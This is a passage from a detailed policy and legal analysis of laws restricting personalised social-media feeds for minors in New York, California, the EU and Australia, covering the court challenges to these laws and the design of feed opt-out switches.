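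The last row depends on the same test. Neither state exempts a feed simply because the child chose who ranks it. The ranker Maya picked left out dieting posts and put people who follow her back at the top. Who follows her back is information about Maya, and she asked for a ranker, not for those particular friends. On a strict reading, the gentlest of her four feeds might therefore count as addictive. A court could accept her choice of ranker as an express request, but a platform facing large penalties may not want to take that risk.

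### Whether parents should be able to consent

New York's law and SB 976 both let a parent consent to their child receiving an addictive feed. Under New York's rules, the child must ask for the feed and agree to the platform contacting a parent, and the parent must pass an age check. The platform must also tell the parent that the child can use the service without the addictive feed. Either the parent or the child can withdraw consent later.

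New York's law leaves the decision to parents, yet NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies that is fighting several such laws in court, complained in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that "New York doesn't need to replace parents". The objection applies better to AB 1709, which gives the parents of a 15-year-old no say, even if they have seen her learn the guitar from recommended videos.

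EPIC (2026) defends California's stricter rule in a letter to the state senate about AB 1709. It argues that asking for consent makes parents enforce the government's rules and leaves children unprotected if their parents agree. Some parents will surely agree just to end an argument. EPIC wanted California to remove the consent option from SB 976 as well, but the option remains for 16- and 17-year-olds.

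Peer pressure is a weaker argument for a single rule on feeds than for a single rule on accounts. A child without a personalised feed can still read her friends' posts and message them, so her family's refusal to allow one doesn't isolate her as refusing her an account would. That makes parental consent easier to justify in a feed limit than in an account ban, at least for older teenagers.

### How California's account ban became a feed limit

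AB 1709 began in February 2026 as only a statement of the legislature's intent to set a minimum age for social media accounts, according to CalMatters. In March and April (LegiScan, *CA AB1709*, 2026), its author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, amended it into an account ban for under-16s modelled on Australia's. The Assembly passed that version 76 to 0 in May. *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, already described it as going after "the design, not the speech".

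An Assembly committee had assumed that a platform could keep young users by giving them accounts without the addictive feed, but EPIC could find nothing in the bill that allowed this. The ban applied to any platform with an addictive feed as a significant part of its service, whoever received that feed. If Instagram had switched off personalisation for every under-16, it would still have had to remove them all for as long as adults kept their personalised feeds.

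In its letter of 18 June, EPIC asked the Senate to ban addictive features instead of banning children from platforms. It argued that a court would be more likely to strike down a law that restricted far more speech than its purpose required. It also said that platforms in Florida, which restricts accounts on services with addictive features, were deleting or suspending young people's accounts without changing the features.

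EPIC also pointed out that a platform can personalise a feed without an account. It can recognise a returning phone by its device identifier and record what its user watches. An account ban doesn't affect that feed, so Australian children who watch logged out may still get one. New York's Act and SB 976 do restrict it, because they apply to anyone who uses the service and to information associated with a device. This is an advantage of feed limits over account bans, and Britain needs extra regulations to achieve something similar.

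Lowenthal agreed to rewrite the bill before its hearing at the Senate Judiciary Committee on 30 June. The main clause had barred platforms from letting users under 16 "create or maintain an account". The new version instead bars platforms from providing those users with "an addictive feature", and another clause confirms that a child may have an account without such features. According to the committee's analysis, users of all ages can be on the same platform, so the company doesn't have to build a separate one for children.

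The rewrite also limited the bill to social media platforms, unless the attorney general adds others by regulation. The earlier version covered any website or app with an addictive feed. It defined addictive features with an open-ended list that included notifications and endless scrolling. The new definition lists only addictive feeds and autoplay, though the attorney general can add more. A 14-year-old in California can therefore scroll through an endless chronological feed, which would be enough to trigger the British ban.

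The Senate passed AB 1709 by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August, and it became law on 10 September. In a statement on the vote, Common Sense Media (2026) linked it to a "landmark Meta settlement" reached the same week, in litigation that had made the industry's own documents public. AB 1709 also applies to Meta's competitors, which the settlement does not bind.

EPIC didn't get everything it had asked for. It wanted California to strengthen SB 976 instead of passing a second law. It also wanted addictive features turned off by default for all users until they ask for them and prove they are adults, and a ban on pestering people to turn them on. The June rewrite includes neither the default nor the ban, but it does let the attorney general add features by regulation, as EPIC had requested.

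The enacted law also looks a little like the ban it replaced. Its chapter in the state code is called "Covered Platform Age Restriction", and its findings still describe a minimum age for social media as "a reasonable and evidence-based measure". EPIC had warned that judges tend to treat a law that looks like a ban as a ban. The operative clauses ought to matter more than the heading, but it was careless to keep wording that opponents can easily quote.

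### Whether the new law still shuts children out

EPIC nevertheless praised lawmakers in September for preserving young people's access to "digital social spaces". Megan Iorio, who runs its work on platforms, said the law provides an "effective" solution, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

EFF had opposed the account ban too, and in July it wrote that the rewritten bill made "no major changes" and was still a ban. In *EFF to Governor Newsom*, Alajaji (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it would keep "virtually every functional recommendation algorithm" from under-16s. She added that it would stop platforms from using even basic inputs, such as whom a user follows or which posts they like.

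Most of this correctly describes what the law does to recommendations. A like is a past interaction with someone else's post, so a platform can't use a child's likes to choose what else to show her. Nor can it use her watch time, comments or shares, which, along with likes, are the main things modern recommenders learn from. The exceptions still allow search, popularity lists, posts picked by an editor and requests for particular authors. An engineer would hesitate to call most of these recommendation algorithms, and none of them can use a child's behaviour to find an obscure channel about beetles that she would enjoy.

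Alajaji is only half right about follows. A platform can still show a child posts from accounts she follows, but it can't use those follows to recommend anything new. If she follows an astronomer, the platform can show her the astronomer's posts, and can move them up if she asks. It can't add a telescope maker's posts on the grounds that people who follow the astronomer usually like that telescope maker.

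But EFF is wrong to conclude that nothing important changed. Under the May version, a 14-year-old would have lost her Instagram account. Under the enacted version, she can have an account, post, message her friends, join conversations and look up anyone she likes. The California Attorney General similarly says that under SB 976, which has a nearly identical definition, young users can still search, follow or block particular sources and see a chronological feed. They can still reach any post under the law, but they lose the software that would have found posts for them.

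For some children this is still a serious loss. The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis service for LGBTQ+ young people, told the Senate that those with supportive online spaces are much less likely to attempt suicide. It was objecting to the account ban, and most of its objection no longer applies to the rewrite, because a teenager who knows what he is looking for can search for it. But a boy who isn't sure that he is gay may not be ready to search for the word. A personalised feed might have shown him people like himself, based on the videos he lingered on.

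The same inference also leads a feed to show dieting videos to a girl who has an eating disorder. The legal definition of an addictive feed doesn't depend on what the posts are about, so the law removes both helpful and harmful discoveries. A law that tried to keep only the helpful ones would have to specify which subjects are good for children, and would be much harder to defend in an American court.

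EFF's point that people rely on recommendations to find an audience also needs qualifying, because the law restricts what a platform shows to under-16s, not whose posts it may recommend. If a 14-year-old posts a song, the platform can still recommend it to adults based on their tastes, but it can't do the same for other 14-year-olds. She therefore loses much of her audience of her own age but keeps the adult one. That is close to the reverse of what most parents would choose, and adult strangers can still come across children this way.

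The law comes closer to banning some platforms than others. Without personalised ranking, minors could still use Instagram to see their friends' photographs and exchange messages. TikTok would be reduced to video search, a chart of popular videos and a feed of followed accounts, whose clips might not be allowed to play automatically.

EFF could also turn out to be right if companies delete children's accounts, as AB 1709 allows, instead of offering children a version without the forbidden features. Florida's experience suggests that some companies will do this. They would still have to pay for age checks, but they wouldn't have to run a second kind of feed or risk a penalty whenever a child got the wrong one.

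New York's Act may have the unintended effect of stopping platforms from deleting young Californians' accounts. It forbids platforms to withhold or degrade a service because they can't give a user an addictive feed, and ZwillGen confirms that a platform can't exclude a minor for lack of parental consent. Any large platform that operates in New York will therefore need a working feed that doesn't use personal data by 25 January, less than four weeks after California's law takes effect. With autoplay turned off, much the same feed should be lawful for a 14-year-old in California, so keeping the account open would cost the company little extra. If platforms delete such accounts anyway, California could copy New York's ban on withholding or degrading the service.

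## Whether a feed's ranking is protected speech in the United States

Companies have challenged both of California's feed limits in court, and the outcome depends mainly on whether ranking posts counts as speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from restricting speech without a good enough reason. The companies' argument has four steps:

1. Choosing and ordering other people's posts is editorial expression, much like choosing the articles in a newspaper.
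2. A law against personalised ranking restricts that expression, and it also restricts what minors can read and watch.
3. A law that restricts speech must pass heightened scrutiny, which means that a court examines how important the government's aim is and how closely the law fits it.
4. These laws fail that test.

Courts apply two levels of heightened scrutiny to laws that restrict speech. A law that targets speech for what it communicates gets strict scrutiny. It must be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. A law that restricts speech regardless of its content gets intermediate scrutiny, which allows it to restrict somewhat more speech than necessary, but not substantially more. If ranking isn't expression, a state needs little justification for limiting it.

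### What *Moody v. NetChoice* left open

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because they hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that platforms engage in protected expression when they compile posts according to their own content standards, citing the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube as examples.

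Meta (2025) based its complaint against SB 976 on this explanation. Meta claims that the law stops it from giving teenagers the "edited compilation[s] of third-party expression" that the Court said the First Amendment protects.

In a footnote, however, the majority said it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would follow if an algorithm only showed each user what it predicted that user would like. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, complains that she raised this "based on nothing in particular". Few real feeds are that simple, since platforms such as Instagram and X also remove some posts and demote others. The courts therefore have to decide how to treat a feed that combines a company's standards with predictions about the user.

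### The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision

The question reached the Ninth Circuit after a district judge in San Jose left most of SB 976 in place. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) described a spectrum for the appeals court. An algorithm that carries out human editorial directions, or promotes the platform's own message, is likely to be protected speech. One that merely gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". A court has to know how a feed works to place it on this spectrum.

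NetChoice, which had sued on behalf of its members, lost on the feed limit because it hadn't supplied that information. It has over a hundred members but named only six platforms that it thought SB 976 covered, and gave detailed evidence about three. Nelson agreed with the district judge that companies would have to take part in any case about their own feeds. NetChoice also wanted the court to strike down the feed limit for everyone, which would have required evidence about every kind of site the law might reach. Nelson wondered about ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, and conceded that providing this evidence might be unrealistic. A trade group will therefore struggle to win this kind of case in the Ninth Circuit, even if it has a good argument about a particular feed.

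Privacy and civil-liberties groups disagreed about the case. EPIC backed California, as did 24 states, including Texas, Utah and New York. EFF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported NetChoice.

In the third step of the companies' argument, NetChoice claimed that SB 976 targets particular content because it focuses on social media and exempts sites for shopping and consumer reviews. Nelson disagreed in the decision, though he called the exemption a close question. The feed limit would therefore probably face only intermediate scrutiny, even if ranking turns out to be expression.

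Two of SB 976's other rules show how much the level of scrutiny matters. The rule hiding like counts from minors by default got strict scrutiny because it stopped platforms from telling a minor a particular fact, and it failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The rule making minors' accounts private by default got intermediate scrutiny and passed. Nelson accepted that private accounts would logically reduce screen time and habit-forming use, without asking for experimental proof. California will hope for the same leniency about feeds, because hardly anyone has tested what removing personalised ranking does for minors. Under strict scrutiny, that lack of evidence could be enough for a court to strike down the feed rules.

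### The feed as a mirror

Meta, Google and TikTok each sued over SB 976 in November 2025, and this time they described their own feeds in detail. They asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the feed limit while the cases went on. Judge Davila of San Jose, whose earlier ruling the Ninth Circuit had reviewed, refused on 5 August 2026. He found that the companies were unlikely to win (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

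Each company said that its feed conveys a message. TikTok's message was that a video fits its values and that the user will find it informative or entertaining. YouTube's was that the user will probably find the videos interesting and enriching, and Meta's was that its services reflect the user's interests. Davila reduced all three to "we think you will find this content interesting". He found that the companies leave the decision about what is interesting to software that predicts it from the user's history, so the result is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

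California's lawyers had illustrated the difference between moderation and personalisation with a fill-in-the-blank sentence: the company is showing you ____ because you will find it interesting. In moderation, people at the company fill in the blank, for example by deciding that they don't want nudity on the platform, while in personalisation the scoring formula does. A user can get cat videos even if nobody at Meta thinks cats are good animals. Davila also quoted EPIC's *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* (2026), which argued that these systems evaluate users, not messages, and so take no account of what the posts mean.

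The companies replied that employees are involved throughout, choosing what the system aims for and monitoring the results. Davila answered that human work on a system doesn't give its output a message, and that maximising engagement isn't a message either. YouTube said it aims for users' long-term satisfaction, but that still involves a prediction about the user, so this didn't help its case.

He also rejected the claim that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Platforms first filter out posts that break their rules and then rank the rest, and SB 976 restricts only the ranking. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, but SB 976 doesn't force platforms to carry any post or stop them from removing posts they dislike.

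Davila added that a company's ranking may promote posts the company condemns in its own rules, such as ones encouraging self-harm. At a hearing in June, California had cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). If TikTok's rules forbid such a video but its ranking recommends it anyway, the recommendation is hard to see as TikTok's opinion.

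The two stages overlap, because platforms also apply their standards when they rank, and people choose the ranking weights. A company that lowered the weight on shares because it thought videos like Maya's diet video were bad for teenagers could fairly claim to be exercising editorial judgement. The mirror comparison suits a feed that only maximises engagement, but it fits less well when a feed follows the company's own idea of what is good for people. SB 976 restricts both kinds of feed if they use the child's data.

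Another good reply for Meta is that *Moody* discussed Facebook's main feed and the majority treated its choices there as expressive. Davila read the majority as addressing only the moderation choices within that feed, and said one such choice doesn't make the whole feed expressive. That is a reasonable reading of a footnote in which the Court avoided the question. But an appeals court could just as reasonably decide that the word "solely" in the footnote excludes any feed that also applies content standards, which would bring most large platforms' feeds back under the main ruling.

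The companies' closest precedent may be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market medicines to those doctors. Like SB 976, the Vermont law restricted the use of personal data to tailor what somebody sees or hears. Davila reasoned that the sales pitch was already speech and the data only made it more effective, whereas a personalised feed has no message to improve. If a higher court rejects the premise that such a feed has no message, this distinction also fails.

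The ruling is provisional, as Davila wrote that more evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional. His findings concern only three companies. Because he found no expression, he did not decide whether the feed limit would pass heightened scrutiny.

The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Davila blocked the law during NetChoice's appeal against his first ruling because he thought the issues "novel, difficult, and important", according to his order on FindLaw. He declined to do so this time, finding on 21 August that complying during the appeals wouldn't cause the companies irreparable harm, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. In September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block the limit, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

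The table shows where these rulings leave SB 976.

| Rule for minors | Can California enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Yes, unless the Ninth Circuit steps in | The three companies haven't shown that their feeds are expression |
| One hour a day of personalised feed, unless a parent changes the limit | Yes, unless the Ninth Circuit steps in | Same reason |
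| No notifications overnight or in school hours without a parent's consent | No | The district court blocked the rule in 2024, and California didn't appeal |
| Like counts hidden by default | No | The rule targets a particular message and isn't the least restrictive option |
| Private accounts by default | Yes | The rule applies whatever the content and is narrow enough |
| Age checks from January 2027 | Undecided | The Ninth Circuit wouldn't rule before the details existed |

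### What young users have a right to receive

Even if a feed is not the company's own speech, the videos in it are speech by the people who made them, and the First Amendment also protects the right of people, including children, to receive speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and said that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

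The companies argued that SB 976 burdens this right. YouTube has 20 billion videos, so a search may not find what a user wants. Davila replied that the law doesn't remove any videos and that minors can still search for them. Nelson had made much the same point. The State of New York's *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae*, supporting California, added that platforms may still recommend whatever responds to a user's own actions. That description is generous, since the law's exception for requests covers particular posts and authors but probably not topics.

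This part of the ruling is the least convincing. The companies relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court said a man could keep obscene films at home, although the Constitution doesn't protect obscenity. Davila distinguished the case partly because it involved obscenity, and partly because the main issue before him was whether the companies were expressing anything. But if people have a right to receive even obscene films in private, a right to receive lawful videos should be easier to establish. And a 15-year-old's right to watch a video doesn't depend on whether YouTube expresses anything by ranking it.

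Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests*, objects that the decision harms minors' ability to view lawful content "efficiently". A law can violate the First Amendment by making speech harder to get, without banning it. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had led most cable operators to take sexually explicit channels off the air for two-thirds of the day. Unlike a feed limit, which treats all subjects alike, that rule singled out one subject. A court would probably ask whether having to search is a substantial burden. It may be for a boy who isn't ready to search for the word "gay". He could bring this claim himself, and it might be more likely to succeed than when the companies made it for him.

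Other courts have been tougher on laws that keep minors off platforms. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) cites decisions against laws in Mississippi, Ohio, Arkansas and Utah, most of which required a parent's consent before a minor could have an account. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

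These decisions make account bans more vulnerable to legal challenge than feed limits, because feed limits still let a child post and comment. American lawmakers therefore have a legal reason to prefer feed limits, whatever the evidence on harm shows.

### The Section 230 argument

The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post and overrides conflicting state laws. They argue that choosing which posts to show, and in what order, is what a publisher does, so a state can't penalise them for it. NetChoice (2026) makes a similar argument against parts of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code.

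California can answer that a feed limit doesn't make a platform responsible for anything in a post. A company can comply by leaving the child's data out of the ranking, without reviewing any posts. But the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* helps the companies. The court held that a website was acting as a publisher of other people's content when it recommended discussion groups to its users.

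This argument fits awkwardly with the claim that a feed is the company's own speech. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a trade-off in which the First Amendment may protect what a platform adds to users' posts, but Section 230 may not. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, reasoned similarly in 2024, when a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the blackout challenge. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it from claims based on them.

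That decision contradicts the August ruling, which found that the same company's feed expressed nothing. If Davila is right, the companies should have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection, because their feeds only pass on what other people posted. They could still lose both the free speech and Section 230 arguments, and Crowell & Moring suggest that his order casts doubt on the trade-off between them. Davila didn't rule on Section 230 because the companies' motions were about free speech and vague wording.

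State attorneys general, school districts and others had sued Meta over harm to young users, and on 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding whether Section 230 applied. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give a company immunity from a lawsuit. Meta therefore can't appeal on this point until the trial court has finished with the case, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. By contrast, a company that sues to block a state law can appeal as soon as a judge refuses it an injunction.

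### The new suits against AB 1709

On 4 November 2026 the three companies sued again, this time over California's law for under-16s. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises the complaints. Google and Meta filed in the Northern District of California, where Davila sits, and TikTok filed in the Central District. All three rely on the First Amendment and Section 230. Google emphasises parents' right to choose, Meta its editorial discretion, and TikTok the redesign it says it would need for younger users.

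EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes the suits as mostly a rehash of arguments Davila rejected in August. That is fair on the first question, whether ranking is expression, because AB 1709 and SB 976 define an addictive feed in almost the same words. But if a court decides that ranking is expression, AB 1709 will be harder to defend than SB 976.

The most important difference is that parents can't consent under AB 1709. Nelson noted that families could opt out of SB 976 if they didn't share California's views about addiction. The companies can also cite SB 976 as proof that California had a less restrictive option, since it already lets parents decide. They now object that parents can't give permission, but Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reported that in 2025 they argued minors have a right to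 receive speech without it.

SB 976 and AB 1709 cover different sites, and that difference could decide which test applies. SB 976 covers any site with a personalised feed, whether or not people use it to socialise, so Nelson rejected the claim that it singles out social media. AB 1709 covers only social media platforms unless the attorney general adds others, so the companies can argue that it targets social interaction as a kind of content. If a court agreed, strict scrutiny would apply. A federal judge accepted a similar argument about Utah's law in 2024.

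Autoplay is hard to describe as an editorial choice, and Google seems to recognise this. According to The Dispute Index, Google argues that Section 230 overrides both the feed limit and the autoplay ban, but that only the feed limit violates the First Amendment.

If platforms delete under-16s' accounts instead of offering a version without the forbidden features, AB 1709 will look more like the laws that courts blocked in Ohio and Arkansas. California can reply that deletion would be the company's choice, but that argument is less persuasive for TikTok than for Instagram, because TikTok's service depends more heavily on recommendations.

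No court appears to have ruled on the new suits yet. The Ninth Circuit's decision on SB 976 will bind both districts where the companies filed, so it may settle much of the dispute over AB 1709. It won't bind the federal courts in New York, which are in a different circuit.

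## A right to switch personalised ranking off

New York and California bar minors from having a personalised feed unless a parent allows it. An off switch lets the user decide instead. If everyone has the switch, platforms don't need to check ages to offer it. People who like their recommendations can keep them, so an American court would probably accept a switch more readily than a feed limit. A company could still object that the law forces it to offer a feed it doesn't want to provide.

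Most large platforms already offer some way to switch personalised ranking off. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* that the switch is usually in a side menu and that no major platform makes the unranked feed the default. X and Threads let people choose posts from accounts they follow as their main feed, but only in the desktop versions. How many people use a switch therefore depends on whether they can find it, whether the platform asks them about it, whether their choice lasts after they close the app, and which feed they get by default.

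Suppose an app has 1,000 users aged 17. Of these, 300 prefer a feed of the accounts they follow, 300 prefer the personalised feed, and 400 will use whichever feed appears when they open the app. These figures are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that everyone with a preference acts on it once the app asks.

| Design of the switch | Users on the followed-accounts feed | Why |
|---|---|---|
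| In a side menu, and the app resets it every time | 10 | One in ten of the 300 finds it, and those 30 bother to use it one time in three |
| In a side menu, and the choice lasts | 30 | The same 30 find it and stay switched |
| A prompt, with the personalised feed for anyone who ignores it | 300 | Everyone who wants the change makes it |
| A prompt that users must answer, with neither option selected in advance | 300 to 700 | The 400 have to pick something, so the wording and order of the options matter |
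| The followed-accounts feed is the default, with an easy way to change it | 700 | Only those who want the personalised feed leave |

All five designs formally give users the same right to switch personalised ranking off. European law requires the switch to exist and be easy to reach, a Dutch court has ruled that the user's choice must also last, and Australia plans to add a prompt.

### What European law requires

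Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. "Very large" means having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and Snapchat. Users of any age can choose the option, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

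The DSA uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her interests or behaviour. A chronological feed uses the list of accounts she follows but doesn't evaluate her, so it qualifies as non-profiled, as does a list of popular posts. TikTok's European alternative to its main feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so switching off personalised ranking there would give Maya something like her popularity feed. A teenager who switches off ranking to escape dieting videos might still see them if they are popular.

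Article 38 doesn't require platforms to make the non-profiled option the default or to ask users about it. Under Article 27, users must be able to change their preferred option at any time, through a control they can reach directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking happens. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. None of these articles states how long a choice has to last.

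Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over that question in 2025. People in the Netherlands could choose a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps returned to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled in urgent proceedings that this broke the DSA. It treated the resetting as a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface design that steers people away from what they want. The court was particularly concerned because the Dutch would elect a new parliament later that month. It gave Meta two weeks to make the apps keep each user's choice and to make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission, not national courts, should handle such cases.

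The ruling interprets the DSA, so it matters well beyond the Netherlands, but the order covered only Dutch users, and €5 million is a small sum for Meta. When the switch resets itself, a user has to turn personalised ranking off every time she opens the app, while the company sets its default only once. If she is trying to scroll less, she has to make that choice again just when she is most tempted to keep scrolling.

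Users who switch personalised ranking off may get a worse app, even if the platform keeps their setting. According to the Australian Government's transcript of the September 2026 press conference launching Australia's plan, one journalist said that people in the EU still had to keep opting out on Instagram and that their profiles no longer looked right. Another said that companies gave those who opted out a stripped-back app without instant messaging. The journalists made these remarks while asking questions, and they aren't findings, but Bits of Freedom had also complained about access to messages. Losing easy access to messages would deter many teenagers from opting out, since friends expecting a reply are one of their main reasons for opening the app. New York directly forbids platforms from degrading a service for users who can't get an addictive feed. A court might reach the same result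 under Article 25 of the DSA, but that is less predictable.

US Senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019, three years before the DSA. It would have required large platforms to tell users when they ranked posts using data about them, and to offer an easy way to switch to a version that didn't. That version could still use information people had deliberately supplied for the purpose, such as saved preferences. The bill would therefore have allowed an astronomy feed for a girl who had asked for one, while the New York and California laws leave unclear whether platforms may offer her one. The Senate passed a version in 2024 as part of a children's online safety bill, but the House never voted on it.

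### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

The Australian government announced its own off switch on 8 September 2026 as part of a "digital duty of care", a general obligation on online services to keep users safe. In *My feed, My Way*, Albanese and Wells promise that platforms will have to notify new and existing users that they can choose a default feed, either one that includes posts the algorithm recommends or one that shows only posts from friends and creators they follow. Wells, the communications minister, described the notification as a pop-up asking people which feed they want to see first, and said they could change their minds "over and over".

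Campaigners had wanted a stronger law that made algorithmic feeds opt-in. In April, the Greens announced a bill to do this, building on work by the campaign group Teach Us Consent (*Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails*, 2026). Opt-in would require platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing them an algorithmic feed (Macquarie University, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*). Most experts also preferred it, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. Asked why she hadn't chosen opt-in, Wells called the government's version "a neutral choice".

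A choice is neutral only if people have to answer. If existing users can swipe the notification away and keep scrolling, the personalised feed is still the default and the plan is an opt-out with a reminder. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) doesn't settle this, because its clauses on the subject don't mention a pop-up. It lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how features such as recommendations work for them. The minister will therefore decide in later rules whether users must answer, how the platform words the question, and whether it may take away other features from people who choose the simpler feed. Wells had no specific answer when the journalist asked what would stop companies doing that.

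The Australian Government took comments on the draft bill for two weeks, until 22 September, and the bill was before Parliament by mid-October, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026). Labor has no majority in the Senate, so it made a deal with the Greens on 24 November. Parliament passed the bill the next day, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported.

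The deal raised the maximum penalty from about A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, that is A$5 billion, about 46 times the old maximum. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law makes an option to turn off algorithms mandatory and also aims to let people sue a platform whose design has harmed them. The Greens don't seem to have won their opt-in default, since GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) still describes a choice, which people could make their starting point every time they sign in. The duty should take effect in late 2027, after a 12-month transition.

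### Which Australians get the choice

The government is offering the choice to people over 16, since younger children can't have accounts on the main platforms. For under-16s, the September draft works more like a feed limit. Social media services would have to turn off recommendations, endless feeds, disappearing posts and counts of views or followers for them, as far as reasonably practicable. This could help protect children who still watch logged out despite the account ban. However, the draft defines a recommender as something that selects posts using information linked to a user's account. If a platform recognised a child's phone and personalised a logged-out feed, its recommendations would fall outside that definition, although the rule against endless feeds would still apply.

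The position of 16- and 17-year-olds is less clear. Albanese and Wells promise them a choice of feed, but the draft also requires services to protect everyone under 18 from harms associated with design features, including recommenders. Michael Davis, a law researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), thinks the most practicable way for platforms to meet that duty will probably be to remove recommenders for this age group too. If he is right, only adults will have the choice, and Australian minors will have either a feed limit or no account.

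Under a literal reading of the draft, a feed of followed accounts is also a recommender, because the list of accounts someone follows is information linked to her account. A platform that removed every recommender for a 17-year-old would leave her with neither of the feeds the government wants her to choose between. The minister can presumably avoid this by specifying the followed-accounts feed as an acceptable alternative, but the rules for older teenagers need to do so explicitly.

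Davis also calls the switch "cumbersome", because a general duty to manage risks could already require a platform to offer one. That may be true, but a specific rule is much easier to enforce. eSafety can open a new account and see whether the question appears, whereas proving that a company had managed the risks of its ranking badly could take years.

### How many people would switch

No large platform appears to publish how many Europeans use the non-profiled option. Even with those figures, low use of a switch in a side menu would be hard to interpret, because people may like their personalised feed, may never have heard of the alternative, or may have given up after the app reset their choice. Wells herself expects that "lots of people" will keep the algorithm for entertainment or to find small local businesses. When a journalist asked how likely people already hooked on their feeds were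 to stop scrolling, Albanese replied only that people would decide.

The best evidence on defaults is still Ofcom's experiment on a mock platform, in which nearly everyone left the protective settings on. If even half as many did so on a real app, a non-profiled default would reach far more people than any switch users have to find. A prompt asking users to choose a feed should reach a number in between, but Ofcom's result doesn't show how many, because its participants didn't have to choose between two feeds.

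Hutchinson points out that Australia could become the largest test so far of social media without algorithmic recommendations. The government will need to compare users carefully, because people who choose the followed-accounts feed will differ from those who don't. They may already be unhappy with how much they scroll, for example. If they turn out to be sadder or to spend less time online than other users, the feed may not be the reason.

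One cheap solution would be to have platforms randomise which option appears first in the prompt. The two groups would start out alike, but because some people simply tap the first button, they would end up with different shares on each feed. Researchers could then compare the groups' sleep, mood and time spent without forcing a feed on anyone. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill already contains a section on researchers' access to platform data, so the minister could plan for such a study before the first prompts go out.

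### Mosseri's objection

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, told Australian journalists on 10 September that the switch would make the app worse for its users. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and satisfaction drops sharply. People also spend less time on the app and miss more posts, he said, and their feeds fill with "companies, brands, and publishers". Constantin (2026) replies in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that the bill's supporters want lower engagement.

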